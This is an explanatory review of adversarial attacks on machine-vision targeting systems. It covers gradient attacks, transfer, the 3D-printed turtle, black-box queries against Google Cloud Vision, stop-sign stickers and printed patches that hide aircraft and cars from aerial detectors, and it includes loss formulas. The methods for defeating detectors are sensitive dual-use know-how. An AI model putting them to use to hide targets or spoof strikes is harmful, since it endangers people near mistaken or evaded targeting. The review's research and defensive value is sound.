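# Image-Recognition Spoofing and the Vulnerability of Machine Vision in Targeting Systems

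## How machines recognise targets and how they can be deceived

Image-recognition spoofing is the practice of making a trained vision model mislabel what is in front of a camera. Armed forces use such models to sort drone video and satellite pictures, to mark vehicles for an analyst and, in some weapons, to steer towards a target. Developers train the model on many labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, rather than giving it a written description of a truck. The result is a statistical rule about pixels, which can fail on a truck that any soldier would recognise. An adversary can exploit that failure to hide a truck or to draw fire onto something else.

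### From pixels to a label

An image classifier, a model that gives a whole image one label, starts from a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. Layers of arithmetic turn the grid into one raw number, called a logit, for each possible label. A function named softmax then converts the logits into scores by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model chooses the label with the highest score. For example, if a model has only three labels and a picture produces logits of 2 for "truck", 1 for "bus" and 0 for "tent", the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model chooses "truck".

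These scores obey the axioms of probability, since each lies between zero and one and together they add up to one, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that this does not guarantee that a score matches how often the model is right. One reason is that softmax responds only to the differences between logits, so logits of −5, −6 and −7 would give "truck" the same 0.67, although every logit has dropped by seven. Softmax must also divide the full score for a picture of a haystack among truck, bus and tent, because the model has no other labels.

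A model is "calibrated" if its scores match its record. Under the standard definition, given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct, and likewise at every other score. To test this, they grouped predictions by score and compared each group's average score with its share of correct answers. On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network was well calibrated. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap partly to training. Once a large network labels almost all its training pictures correctly, it can reduce its training penalty further only by pushing its scores closer to one.

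Some later large networks have not shown this overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration decayed less when the pictures changed. Even perfect calibration would be of limited help against an opponent, because calibration describes an average over pictures drawn from some population, and an opponent who paints a truck presents the system with a picture from outside that population. A score of 0.95 on that picture could be wrong without contradicting the developers' measurements.

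### Boxes, thresholds and two kinds of error

A reconnaissance image rarely shows one object filling the frame, so targeting work mostly needs an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels each box. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the YOLO family of detectors, which much of the published work on attacks has tested. The first version divided the picture into a grid of seven by seven cells and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Each box had a confidence value, which combined the estimated chance that it contained an object with an estimate of how well it fitted that object. Each cell also had a probability for each of 20 classes, assuming an object was there. The detector multiplied the box confidence by the class probability, so a confidence of 0.9 and a truck probability of 0.8 gave a score of 0.72 for "truck". Software then dropped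 every box that scored below a chosen threshold and removed duplicates.

An attacker can also lower the objectness score, which is the estimate that a box contains any object at all. If a painted pattern lowers this score in the example from 0.9 to 0.5, the final score falls to 0.40. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the truck disappears from the output, even though its class probabilities have not changed. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) compared the two methods on patches meant to hide people. Patches computed to lower the "person" score tended to switch the label to another class, and one came to resemble a teddy bear. Patches computed to lower objectness avoided this and were less tied to a particular class.

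Detector designs have since changed, and attacks have had to change with them. According to *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), YOLOv7 still has an objectness score, while attacks on YOLOv8 and several other detectors must target the class scores directly. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review by Sapkota and Karkee (2025, revised September 2026), describes a further change in YOLO27, whose larger versions predict a set of objects directly instead of producing many overlapping boxes to be filtered later. The accuracy figures for YOLO27 are preliminary, and a new architecture is not evidence of resistance to deception.

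Whatever the design, someone has to choose the threshold. A false negative is a real target missed, and a false positive is a non-target labelled as a target. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Developers usually set it using pictures like those used in training, so it may not suit the place where the system is used. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises two studies of civilian road detectors. Oksuz and colleagues tuned thresholds on one set of driving pictures and tested on another, and the errors were mostly missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues corrected a detector's scores for foggy scenes, which improved the scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that calibration can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, with the detector giving high scores to wrong detections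 or low scores to correct ones. All of these failures can occur without an enemy trying to deceive the detector.

### From a picture to a strike

Military planners describe an attack as a chain of steps. Chen's *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* uses a common six-step version (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and includes classification and identification in the "fix" step.

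When a reconnaissance drone films a truck on a road, a detector puts a box around the truck (detection) and labels it "truck" (classification). Identification goes further and establishes whose truck it is and what it is doing there. An army supply truck and a farmer's lorry can look alike from above, and a detector trained only to find trucks cannot tell them apart. Tracking software then keeps the box on the truck from frame to frame. In the decision step, commanders weigh the target's priority, the likely harm to people nearby and the rules of engagement before a weapon engages.

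Recognition is the first step in this chain, so an error there affects every later step. Chen illustrated this with a commercial wargame in which one side attacked the other's airfield. When the airfield was fully recognisable, the attack took about six minutes and the attacker lost no aircraft. To represent a deceptive pattern on the target, Chen then cut the probability-like coefficient for recognising the airfield from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The reconnaissance drone had to fly within about three nautical miles of the airfield, where air defences shot it down, and the attacker gave up after about 31 minutes, having lost four aircraft. The exercise shows how heavily the rest of an operation can depend on the initial recognition, but Chen chose the size of the effect by hand, so it is not evidence of whether any pattern would work.

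Where a person can catch the error depends on how the system uses the label. In a system that assists an analyst, the model draws boxes on imagery and the analyst examines them before anything else happens. The analyst is well placed to notice a false positive because the box draws attention to it. A false negative is much harder to notice because there is no box, and the analyst may never look at that part of the image.

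With a homing drone, an operator identifies a target, such as a truck, on a video feed, and the software holds the aim for the last stretch of flight, perhaps after the radio link has failed. The software can still lose the truck or switch to something similar beside it when the operator may be unable to intervene. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so people have to apply their judgement before launch, when choosing the area, time and type of target. The detection threshold then partly determines what the weapon attacks, which a person would otherwise decide at the moment of attack.

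Writers on the subject often distinguish a person "in the loop", who must approve an action, from a person "on the loop", who supervises and can stop it. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, recommended keeping people in one of these positions as a defence against computed attacks, but he recognised that this defence has limits. Intelligence systems collect more than people can examine, some sensors discard the original image after a first automatic filter, and there may be no time to look at an image that is kept. A commander who personally approves every strike can therefore still be relying on information about the battlefield that no person has checked.

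### One truck, three deceptions

A crew can try to hide a truck from a detector by covering it with a pattern computed against the detection model. *TACO* (2024) describes such a camouflage, designed to defeat YOLOv8. The method renders the truck in software with a trial texture, runs the image through the detector, and calculates how to change the texture to lower the scores of the boxes over the truck. Another term in the calculation disrupts the placement of the boxes. After many repetitions, the texture should produce false negatives, at least in rendered images. A similar calculation can aim for a chosen wrong label, as with a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

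The calculation needs information about the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. The attacker can then compute exactly how each change to the input would move the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit pictures and observe the answers. Grey-box attacks lie between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. The taxonomy reports that recent black-box methods can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, but that assumes a model that answers queries, as a cloud service does. An enemy's drone generally doesn't, so the truck's crew would more likely depend on a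 captured drone or on transfer, which means computing the pattern against a substitute model and hoping it works on the real one.

A person looking at a picture of the truck with a computed pattern on it would probably see a truck with odd paint, which is why Danks claims that human performance is "strongly robust" against such attacks. The claim is fair for patterns built around a model's peculiarities, if the person gets a clear look, but it does not extend to every kind of deception.

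The crew could also disguise the truck without any mathematics, by bolting a timber frame over the cab and hanging rags and scrap from it. This gives the model an out-of-distribution input, a picture unlike those it learned from. Redmon and colleagues conceded that their detector struggled with objects in "new or unusual aspect ratios or configurations", and a truck under a timber frame fits that description. The crew needs no access to the model, only a reasonable guess about what its training pictures lacked. Here too the aim is a false negative or a harmless label. But nobody can work out the effect in advance without the model, and the detector may still pick out the wheels and report a truck. Some disguises also fool people. Good netting can hide a vehicle from both a human observer and the model, whereas dazzle paint, bold contrasting shapes on the vehicle's sides, leaves it in plain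 view of the human.

Finally, the crew can park the real truck in a barn and leave a plywood one on the road. A decoy is meant to cause a false positive. Its builder must know what the target looks like to the sensors in use, which for an infrared camera includes a warm engine, but doesn't need to know anything about the model. Decoys were in use long before machine vision, and they usually have to fool people too. Human review may therefore be less useful against them, since an analyst who would be suspicious of a strangely painted truck may well approve a strike on a convincing plywood one.

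### Altering the file and altering the scene

All three of the crew's options alter the scene in front of the camera. Much of the research on computed patterns began with a simpler task, altering the image file after capture. An attacker who controls the file can change every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the limit on this change the perturbation budget. In war, the attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the model, for example through a hacked link or a corrupted archive. An attacker with that access might have more direct ways to do harm.

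An attacker who alters the physical scene does not need to break into the system, but the alteration must work in real conditions. Vassilev and colleagues list changes in distance, angle and lighting and the limits of the camera among the obstacles. They also note that detectors are harder to evade than classifiers because the attack must succeed in many boxes of different sizes. Paint also fades and collects mud. Success rates on altered image files are therefore weak evidence of how well a painted truck would evade detection. An attack that succeeds on rendered trucks, as in *TACO*, must still work despite the effects of printing, weather and the camera lens.

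Even outdoor trials do not fully reproduce battlefield conditions. *SABER*, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme for testing military AI, is based on the observation that researchers have mostly tested these attacks under "relatively pristine control". DARPA's programme page says that no one has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". This uncertainty gives no reason to assume either that a fielded detector would find a painted truck or that it would miss it.

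### Evasion, poisoning and model theft

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can control and know. Poisoning happens during training. An attacker who slips altered images into the training data might teach a detector to ignore any truck with a yellow square on its roof, then paint yellow squares on his own trucks. Evasion changes the input a trained model receives in use, without changing the model itself. In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction and classes as a privacy attack, the attacker tries to recover the architecture or parameters of a secret model. This is often a step towards evasion, since a good enough copy lets him work almost as if he had white-box knowledge of the original.

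The cases that follow are all evasion. A computed pattern fits NIST's definition exactly, because the definition centres on inputs altered to change a model's answer. Disguises and decoys fit more loosely, but the taxonomy's examples from outside the laboratory support including them. Vassilev and colleagues count as evasion more than 80,000 attempts to fool an American identity-checking service in the second half of 2020 by wearing masks, using deepfakes or presenting pictures of somebody else. They also cite a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

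## A printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the common assumption that a network that labels a photograph correctly should also label correctly any copy that differs too little for a person to notice. They searched for exceptions. For a picture x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label. An exact search is too hard for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label. The loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce, and it is low when the network gives that label a high score.

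They found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, an early network for labelling photographs, labelled a row of altered pictures "ostrich", although to a person they looked the same as the originals. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, computed changes averaging 0.058 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 made one small network misclassify every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues named the altered pictures adversarial examples. They described them as "pockets" that random sampling around a picture hardly ever finds, which would explain why ordinary testing had missed them.

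### A small step at every pixel

The original search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one and L is the loss for the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL has one number per pixel, which is how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker uses only the sign of each number, brightening the pixel by ε if it is positive and darkening it by ε if it is negative. Every pixel therefore changes by the full perturbation budget, ε.

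A linear model shows why this works. Suppose the model computes its logit for "truck" by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the products. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. He darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the logit by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical sum is 0.0002 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.02.

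In the earlier example, with logits of 2 for "truck", 1 for "bus" and 0 for "tent", a drop of 2 in the first logit alone would make "bus" the top label, with a score of 0.58. The random noise would leave the "truck" logit at about 1.98 or 2.02, a change too small to notice in the output. The difference between the two shifts increases with the size of the picture, because the computed shift grows with the number of pixels and the random shift grows only with the square root of that number.

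Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Designers build them largely from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. On handwritten digits, the one-step attack with ε = 0.25 gave one deep network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, though people could still read the digits easily. The attack could work on photographs with a much smaller ε. GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, changed its label for one picture when each pixel moved by roughly the smallest step an image file can record.

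A one-step attack is limited because the gradient describes the network accurately only near the original picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the attack produces error rates of about 63% to 69% when each pixel may change by 2 to 32 brightness levels, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Allowing a change sixteen times larger therefore helped the attacker very little.

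Iterated attacks get around this by taking many small steps. The attacker changes each pixel by a fraction of the allowed limit, ε, recomputes the gradient for the new picture, and repeats. If a pixel ends up more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit. This is called projected gradient descent. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first iterated version of the gradient-sign attack. An attacker could also use their version to aim for a particular wrong label, by lowering the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

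### Why separate models make the same mistakes

Each of these calculations needs the model's gradient, so an attacker who cannot inspect the enemy's detector has to compute adversarial examples against another model and rely on them to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial examples against one network and tested them on others, including networks trained on a separate half of the training digits. A "relatively large fraction" of the examples still caused errors.

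Examples computed against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled that network every time, a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, and a simple linear classifier 38.2% of the time. The linear classifier already got about 7% of unaltered training digits wrong. Examples computed against the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit one only 6.6% of the time. These are small networks and simple pictures, but the results show that an attack that always works on the model it was built for can still fail most of the time against a similar one.

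Goodfellow and colleagues attributed both the errors and their transfer to near-linearity. Their best evidence is that purely linear models, which are much simpler than deep networks, fail in the same way. A linear classifier that misclassified 1.6% of handwritten threes and sevens got 99% wrong after the one-step attack. The attack's success against deep networks is further evidence, because a step calculated from a straight-line approximation should not work so well if the networks were strongly nonlinear. Near-linearity explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it explains less about what the changes consist of or why a network would give weight to patterns that people cannot see.

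*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that those patterns are useful. It defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, and calls a feature useful if that number correlates with the correct label. Some useful features are robust, which means they stay correlated with the label even after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed within a set limit. Others are useful on ordinary pictures, but a small change can reverse their correlation with the label. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it learns both kinds. A tail or a pair of ears, which a person sees as a natural sign of a dog, is to the network one of many predictive patterns.

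"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, the researchers drew a new label at random, then altered the picture slightly until a standard network gave it that label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" in the new training set while still looking like a dog to any person, so almost the whole set appeared mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set, and it classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. Since the dog itself could not have taught the network anything about cats, the small alteration must have contained a pattern also found in photographs of real cats.

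In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training set using a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked pictures with their correct labels. They started each new picture from an unrelated one and adjusted it until this network's last internal layer responded to it as it had to the original. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that kept good accuracy under attack. When they rebuilt the pictures with a standard network instead, the resulting classifier had almost no resistance. So at least part of the weakness lies in the data, not only in how networks learn from it.

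This account offers a natural explanation for transfer. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn similar fragile features, so an alteration that reverses those features will mislead both. The account is also compatible with near-linearity, which concerns how small changes add up.

Later work disputes how widely the account applies. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many fragile features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than patterns foreign to human vision. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if such features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and argues that it cannot. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs", which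 exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and use no predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for this, citing examples by another researcher, Nakkiran, that did not depend on fragile features.

The dispute matters to anyone painting a truck to fool a detector. The pattern has a fair chance against an unseen detector trained on similar imagery if it works by reversing predictive features, but would probably fail if it only exploits a blind spot in the substitute model. The attacker may not know which kind of pattern he has until a drone carrying the real detector flies over.

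### The turtle

Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that printed adversarial examples could still fool a classifier through a phone camera held almost square to the page. Other researchers then found that the effect faded when the viewpoint changed, and some concluded that real systems might not be at risk.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by putting the changes of viewpoint into the calculation. Their method is called expectation over transformation. A transformation t is anything that might happen between the object and the classifier: a rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light, noise in the camera. An ordinary attack searches for the alteration that works best on one picture. This one searches for the alteration with the best average result over many randomly drawn transformations. In symbols, it chooses x′ to maximise

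average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term rewards a high score for the chosen wrong label after the transformation. The second penalises visible change, measured in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

For a solid object, x is the coloured texture on its surface, and t includes rendering the object from some angle. For a given pose, every pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of points on the texture plus a constant, so the attacker can work back from the classifier's score to calculate how to recolour each point on the surface. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 poses at a time and drew new ones at every step. For objects they meant to print, they also included lighting changes, camera noise and the 3D printer's large colour errors.

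They attacked Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier to which they had full access. In simulation, they picked twenty wrong labels at random for each of ten 3D models, made a version of the model to trigger each one, and tested all 200 versions in 100 random poses each. On average, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in 83.4% of poses and the correct label in 1.1%.

The researchers then printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso", as intended, in 59 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 31, and labelled it correctly in 10. It labelled prints with normal colouring correctly every time.

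Rifle was chosen at random as the target label. When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, the next most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", so the texture had evidently pushed its output towards guns in general. If a system treated all weapons alike, most of the 16 "other" errors might have been as harmful as the 82 intended ones.

The turtle showed that a physical object could fool a classifier from many directions, though under fairly easy conditions. The object filled the picture, so the classifier did not have to find it. In the calculation, the camera's distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 of the renderer's units, a much narrower range than a drone covers as it approaches a truck. Athalye and colleagues noted that a wider range of conditions generally needs a more visible alteration, and that the method guarantees nothing outside the range the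 attacker chose. They photographed only two printed objects, the turtle and a baseball, and the baseball was noticeably less effective. Averaging over views nevertheless spread quickly and underlies much of the later work on printed patches for people and vehicles.

### Machine guns, a helicopter and a model nobody could open

The turtle's makers also had the advantage of full access to the model. LabSix, the student group behind the turtle, conceded in a short post, *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), that the assumption of full access is "rarely applicable" to systems in use. Three of the turtle's four makers therefore tried to do without such access. In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) attacked models that they could only send pictures to.

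Their method estimates the gradient by trial. The attacker makes many copies of the picture, adds a different random pattern of noise to each, and submits them. He gives a large weight to patterns that raise the score of the label he wants, and the weighted average of the patterns roughly matches the direction of the true gradient. He changes the picture slightly in that direction and repeats the process. When Inception-v3's scores were visible but its internals were hidden, the method made it give the attacker's chosen wrong label to 99.2% of 1,000 pictures, with an average of 24,780 queries per picture. With only the top ten labels visible, the success rate was 95.5% and the average rose to 104,342 queries.

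The researchers also tried Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. It returned a short list of labels with scores that were apparently neither probabilities nor logits, and Google published no full list of possible labels. The researchers took a picture of machine guns, which the service had labelled with terms such as "weapon" and "firearm", and altered it to lower the highest score of any label resembling "gun". With a budget of 0.1, about 25 brightness steps, those labels disappeared. Morris (2017), in Fortune's *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns Was a Helicopter*, reported that the service now identified the four guns as probably a helicopter. The alteration was designed only to remove the gun labels, so the helicopter label was apparently an accident.

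In another test, the researchers chose in advance which label they wanted the service to return. They started with a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it into one of skiers, keeping "dog" among the returned labels at every stage. The service still returned "dog" for the final picture, which looked like skiers to a person.

These demonstrations used single pictures and gave no success rate for the service as a whole. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) later reported one for an attack that combined transfer with queries. It computed each alteration against 20 substitute models and used the service's answers to adjust it. The attack changed the top label on 91% of 100 pictures that Google's service had labelled correctly, and needed an average of 2.9 queries per picture. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is much easier to achieve than a specific one. In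 a targeting system, it can be serious either to miss a weapon or to mistake a harmless object for one. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an altered picture of camera equipment received weapon labels.

All of this happened in image files, as Morris pointed out at the time. A query-only attack needs far more queries to produce an image that still fools the classifier when the view changes. Ilyas and colleagues combined their method with expectation over transformation, requiring only that each image still work when rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. Across ten examples, they needed an average of 3.78 million queries per example.

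### Stop signs on real roads

Traffic signs have been the closest civilian test of whether these attacks work on deployed products. A sign stands outdoors, the camera approaches it from a distance, and the attacker has access to the sign but not the car.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Like the turtle's makers, they averaged over conditions, but they used real photographs of signs at different distances and angles as well as simulated changes. They confined the alteration to small areas of the sign and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. To choose the areas, they first computed an alteration over the whole sign, using a method that favoured a few strong changes, then placed the stickers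 where those changes were concentrated. The stickers resembled ordinary graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore.

The stickers made one classifier give the intended label in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a car driving towards the sign. A second classifier gave the intended label in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames. The researchers had built both classifiers and had full access to them. Both classifiers worked on pictures already cropped to the sign.

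Critics objected to the cropping. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that a car has to detect a sign before it can misread it, and that the detectors of the time still detected these signs. Eykholt's group soon extended the attack to a YOLO detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a production car's sign reader in real driving. By then there was evidence that such an attack could work on a commercial product, but not that it usually would.

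Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in 2025, measured how often such attacks work on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one that recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign to test. The team tested the three published methods for hiding a sign from a recognition system that had already transferred from one recognition model to another in physical tests: RP2, the detector version of Eykholt's stickers, and two later methods, SIB and FTE.

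Wang's group computed each attack against two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations. They drove each car past the printed signs three times, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. None of the original teams had released its code, so the group rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams and checked that the copies worked about as well as reported, or better, on the original kind of target.

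In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both tested the same car on stop signs, the attack succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. That car shows that some products are highly vulnerable, and Wang and colleagues were surprised that one attack with a reported transfer rate below 20% worked on it every time. But an attacker who put stickers on a sign without knowing which car was coming would usually have failed.

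Part of the explanation may be that the cars store a sign in memory after recognising it. In a separate experiment, the team showed a parked car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four models still had the sign in memory. A single correct recognition during the approach is therefore enough to defeat an attack that hides a sign. The same memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because the car also stores a single mistaken recognition.

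The arithmetic is severe. Suppose an approach contains five moments at which the car could commit a sign to memory, and an attack has an even chance of working at each. A hiding attack must work at all five, which happens 0.5⁵ or about 3% of the time. An appearing attack needs only one success and gets it about 97% of the time. Measured frame by frame, both attacks would have a success rate of 50%. Wang and colleagues applied a more general version of this calculation to the three attacks, this time with full access to the models and at ordinary road speeds:

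| Hiding attack | Transfer rate in its original paper | Successful combinations on production cars | Full access: average success per frame | Full access: estimated success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The last two columns suggest that much of the published success came from frames that would not have changed what the driver saw. For instance, RP2 hid the stop sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

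Memory cannot be the whole explanation. One car had no such memory for stop signs and still resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that fell for two attacks did have one. The attacks may also have failed to transfer from the substitute models to the cars' own, and nobody outside the manufacturers knows how similar those models are. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor but do not settle the causes. They rule out map data as the reason the attacks failed, because no map would have shown temporary signs on a car park roof.

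The low test speed may also have made the sign harder to hide than it would be on a road. For safety, the cars drove at no more than 5 mph. The last 30 metres take about 13 seconds at that speed, but just over two at 30 mph. If the cars' memory works as the team modelled it, the slow approach gave them several times as many chances to recognise the sign, so the 6.67% figure could understate the danger at normal speeds. The figure also comes from tests in bright, steady light, with three runs per combination and attacks published by 2022.

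With memory of earlier detections included and no access to the target model, SIB's estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making a false one appear. If a targeting system kept its detections in the same way, hiding a truck from it would be harder, but a false truck would need to be detected only once.

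## Printed patches that hide cars from aerial detectors

A crew that wants to hide a car from a drone controls very little of the picture. An attacker with the image file can change every pixel slightly, but the crew cannot recolour the road, the shadows or the neighbouring cars. Changes of a few brightness steps would also be lost among the printer's errors and the camera's noise. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that alters only one part of the scene but can alter it strongly, using any printable colour.

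Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* with a sticker computed to make classifiers label images as toasters. When they put a printed copy on a table, the classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. They had computed a single pattern to work in any scene and under many changes of view, so its user would not need to know the lighting, camera angle or what else was in the picture. Anyone could download and print such a pattern.

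To hide a car from an aerial detector, a printed patch has to lower the score of the detector's box around the car. A striking enough patch can make a classifier label a whole image "toaster", but putting that patch on a car's roof does not by itself remove the box. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* lowered detection scores for people in front of a camera, and much of the aerial work adapts its method.

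### What height does to a pattern

A patch photographed from the air covers few pixels. The median labelled object in VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, is only 34 pixels across, according to *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022). *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) calculates the effect on a patch two metres wide with 256 coloured dots along each side. If each image pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, the patch is about 36 pixels wide. About seven dots in each direction then merge into one pixel, so fine detail averages out and only coarse blotches of colour remain.

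The view also changes as the drone moves. In the simulated city that Shrestha and colleagues used, the median visible area of a vehicle fell from 5,455 pixels at a height of 20 metres to 694 at 60 metres. A flat roof seen from 70 degrees off the vertical appears about a third of its full length. Fog and low sun alter the colours, which printing has already dulled. On a printed chart of 216 colours, average colour intensity was 46% lower than the file specified. The camera then processes the image, for example with white balance and compression, before the detector receives it. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues which found that differences between cameras can strongly affect whether a patch works.

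### Aircraft in satellite pictures

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tried patches on large aircraft because these are hard to cover quickly with nets. The group, which included researchers from the Dutch defence ministry, computed patches to fool the YOLOv2 detector and pasted them onto planes in overhead images. They rotated the patches at random while computing them, because a plane seen from above can face any direction. For comparison, they also pasted on random-noise patches of the same size, since covering part of a plane with anything makes it harder to detect.

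They scored the results by average precision, which measures how well a detector avoids missed objects and false boxes across all thresholds. They counted the detector's own boxes on the unaltered pictures as correct, so the score started at 100%. A patch one fifth as wide and high as the box around the plane cut the score to 5.6%, while a patch of noise the same size cut it to 52.3%. A patch half as wide and high, covering 1% of the box, cut the score to 37.8%, while noise cut it to 94.0%. The smaller patch hid fewer planes, but nearly all of its effect came from the computed pattern.

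Position and colour mattered too. When the larger patch lay beside the plane, average precision fell only to 83.3%, and a less colourful version of the small patch was also much less effective than the original. Adhikari and colleagues considered patches a realistic alternative to camouflage nets but had not printed one.

### Three cars and a sheet of paper

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, did print their patches. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They fitted patches to three cars of their own, one grey, one white and one blue, and ran the video through a YOLOv3 detector retrained on overhead pictures of cars. Woo and Lee returned to the same attack in 2026, with new digital tests and an extra placement. Both papers compute the patch by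 minimising the same loss:

L = highest objectness score + 0.01 · NPS + 2.5 · TV

The first term is meant to hide the car. The detector still finds the car if even one of its boxes keeps a high score, so the calculation always lowers the highest objectness score in the picture.

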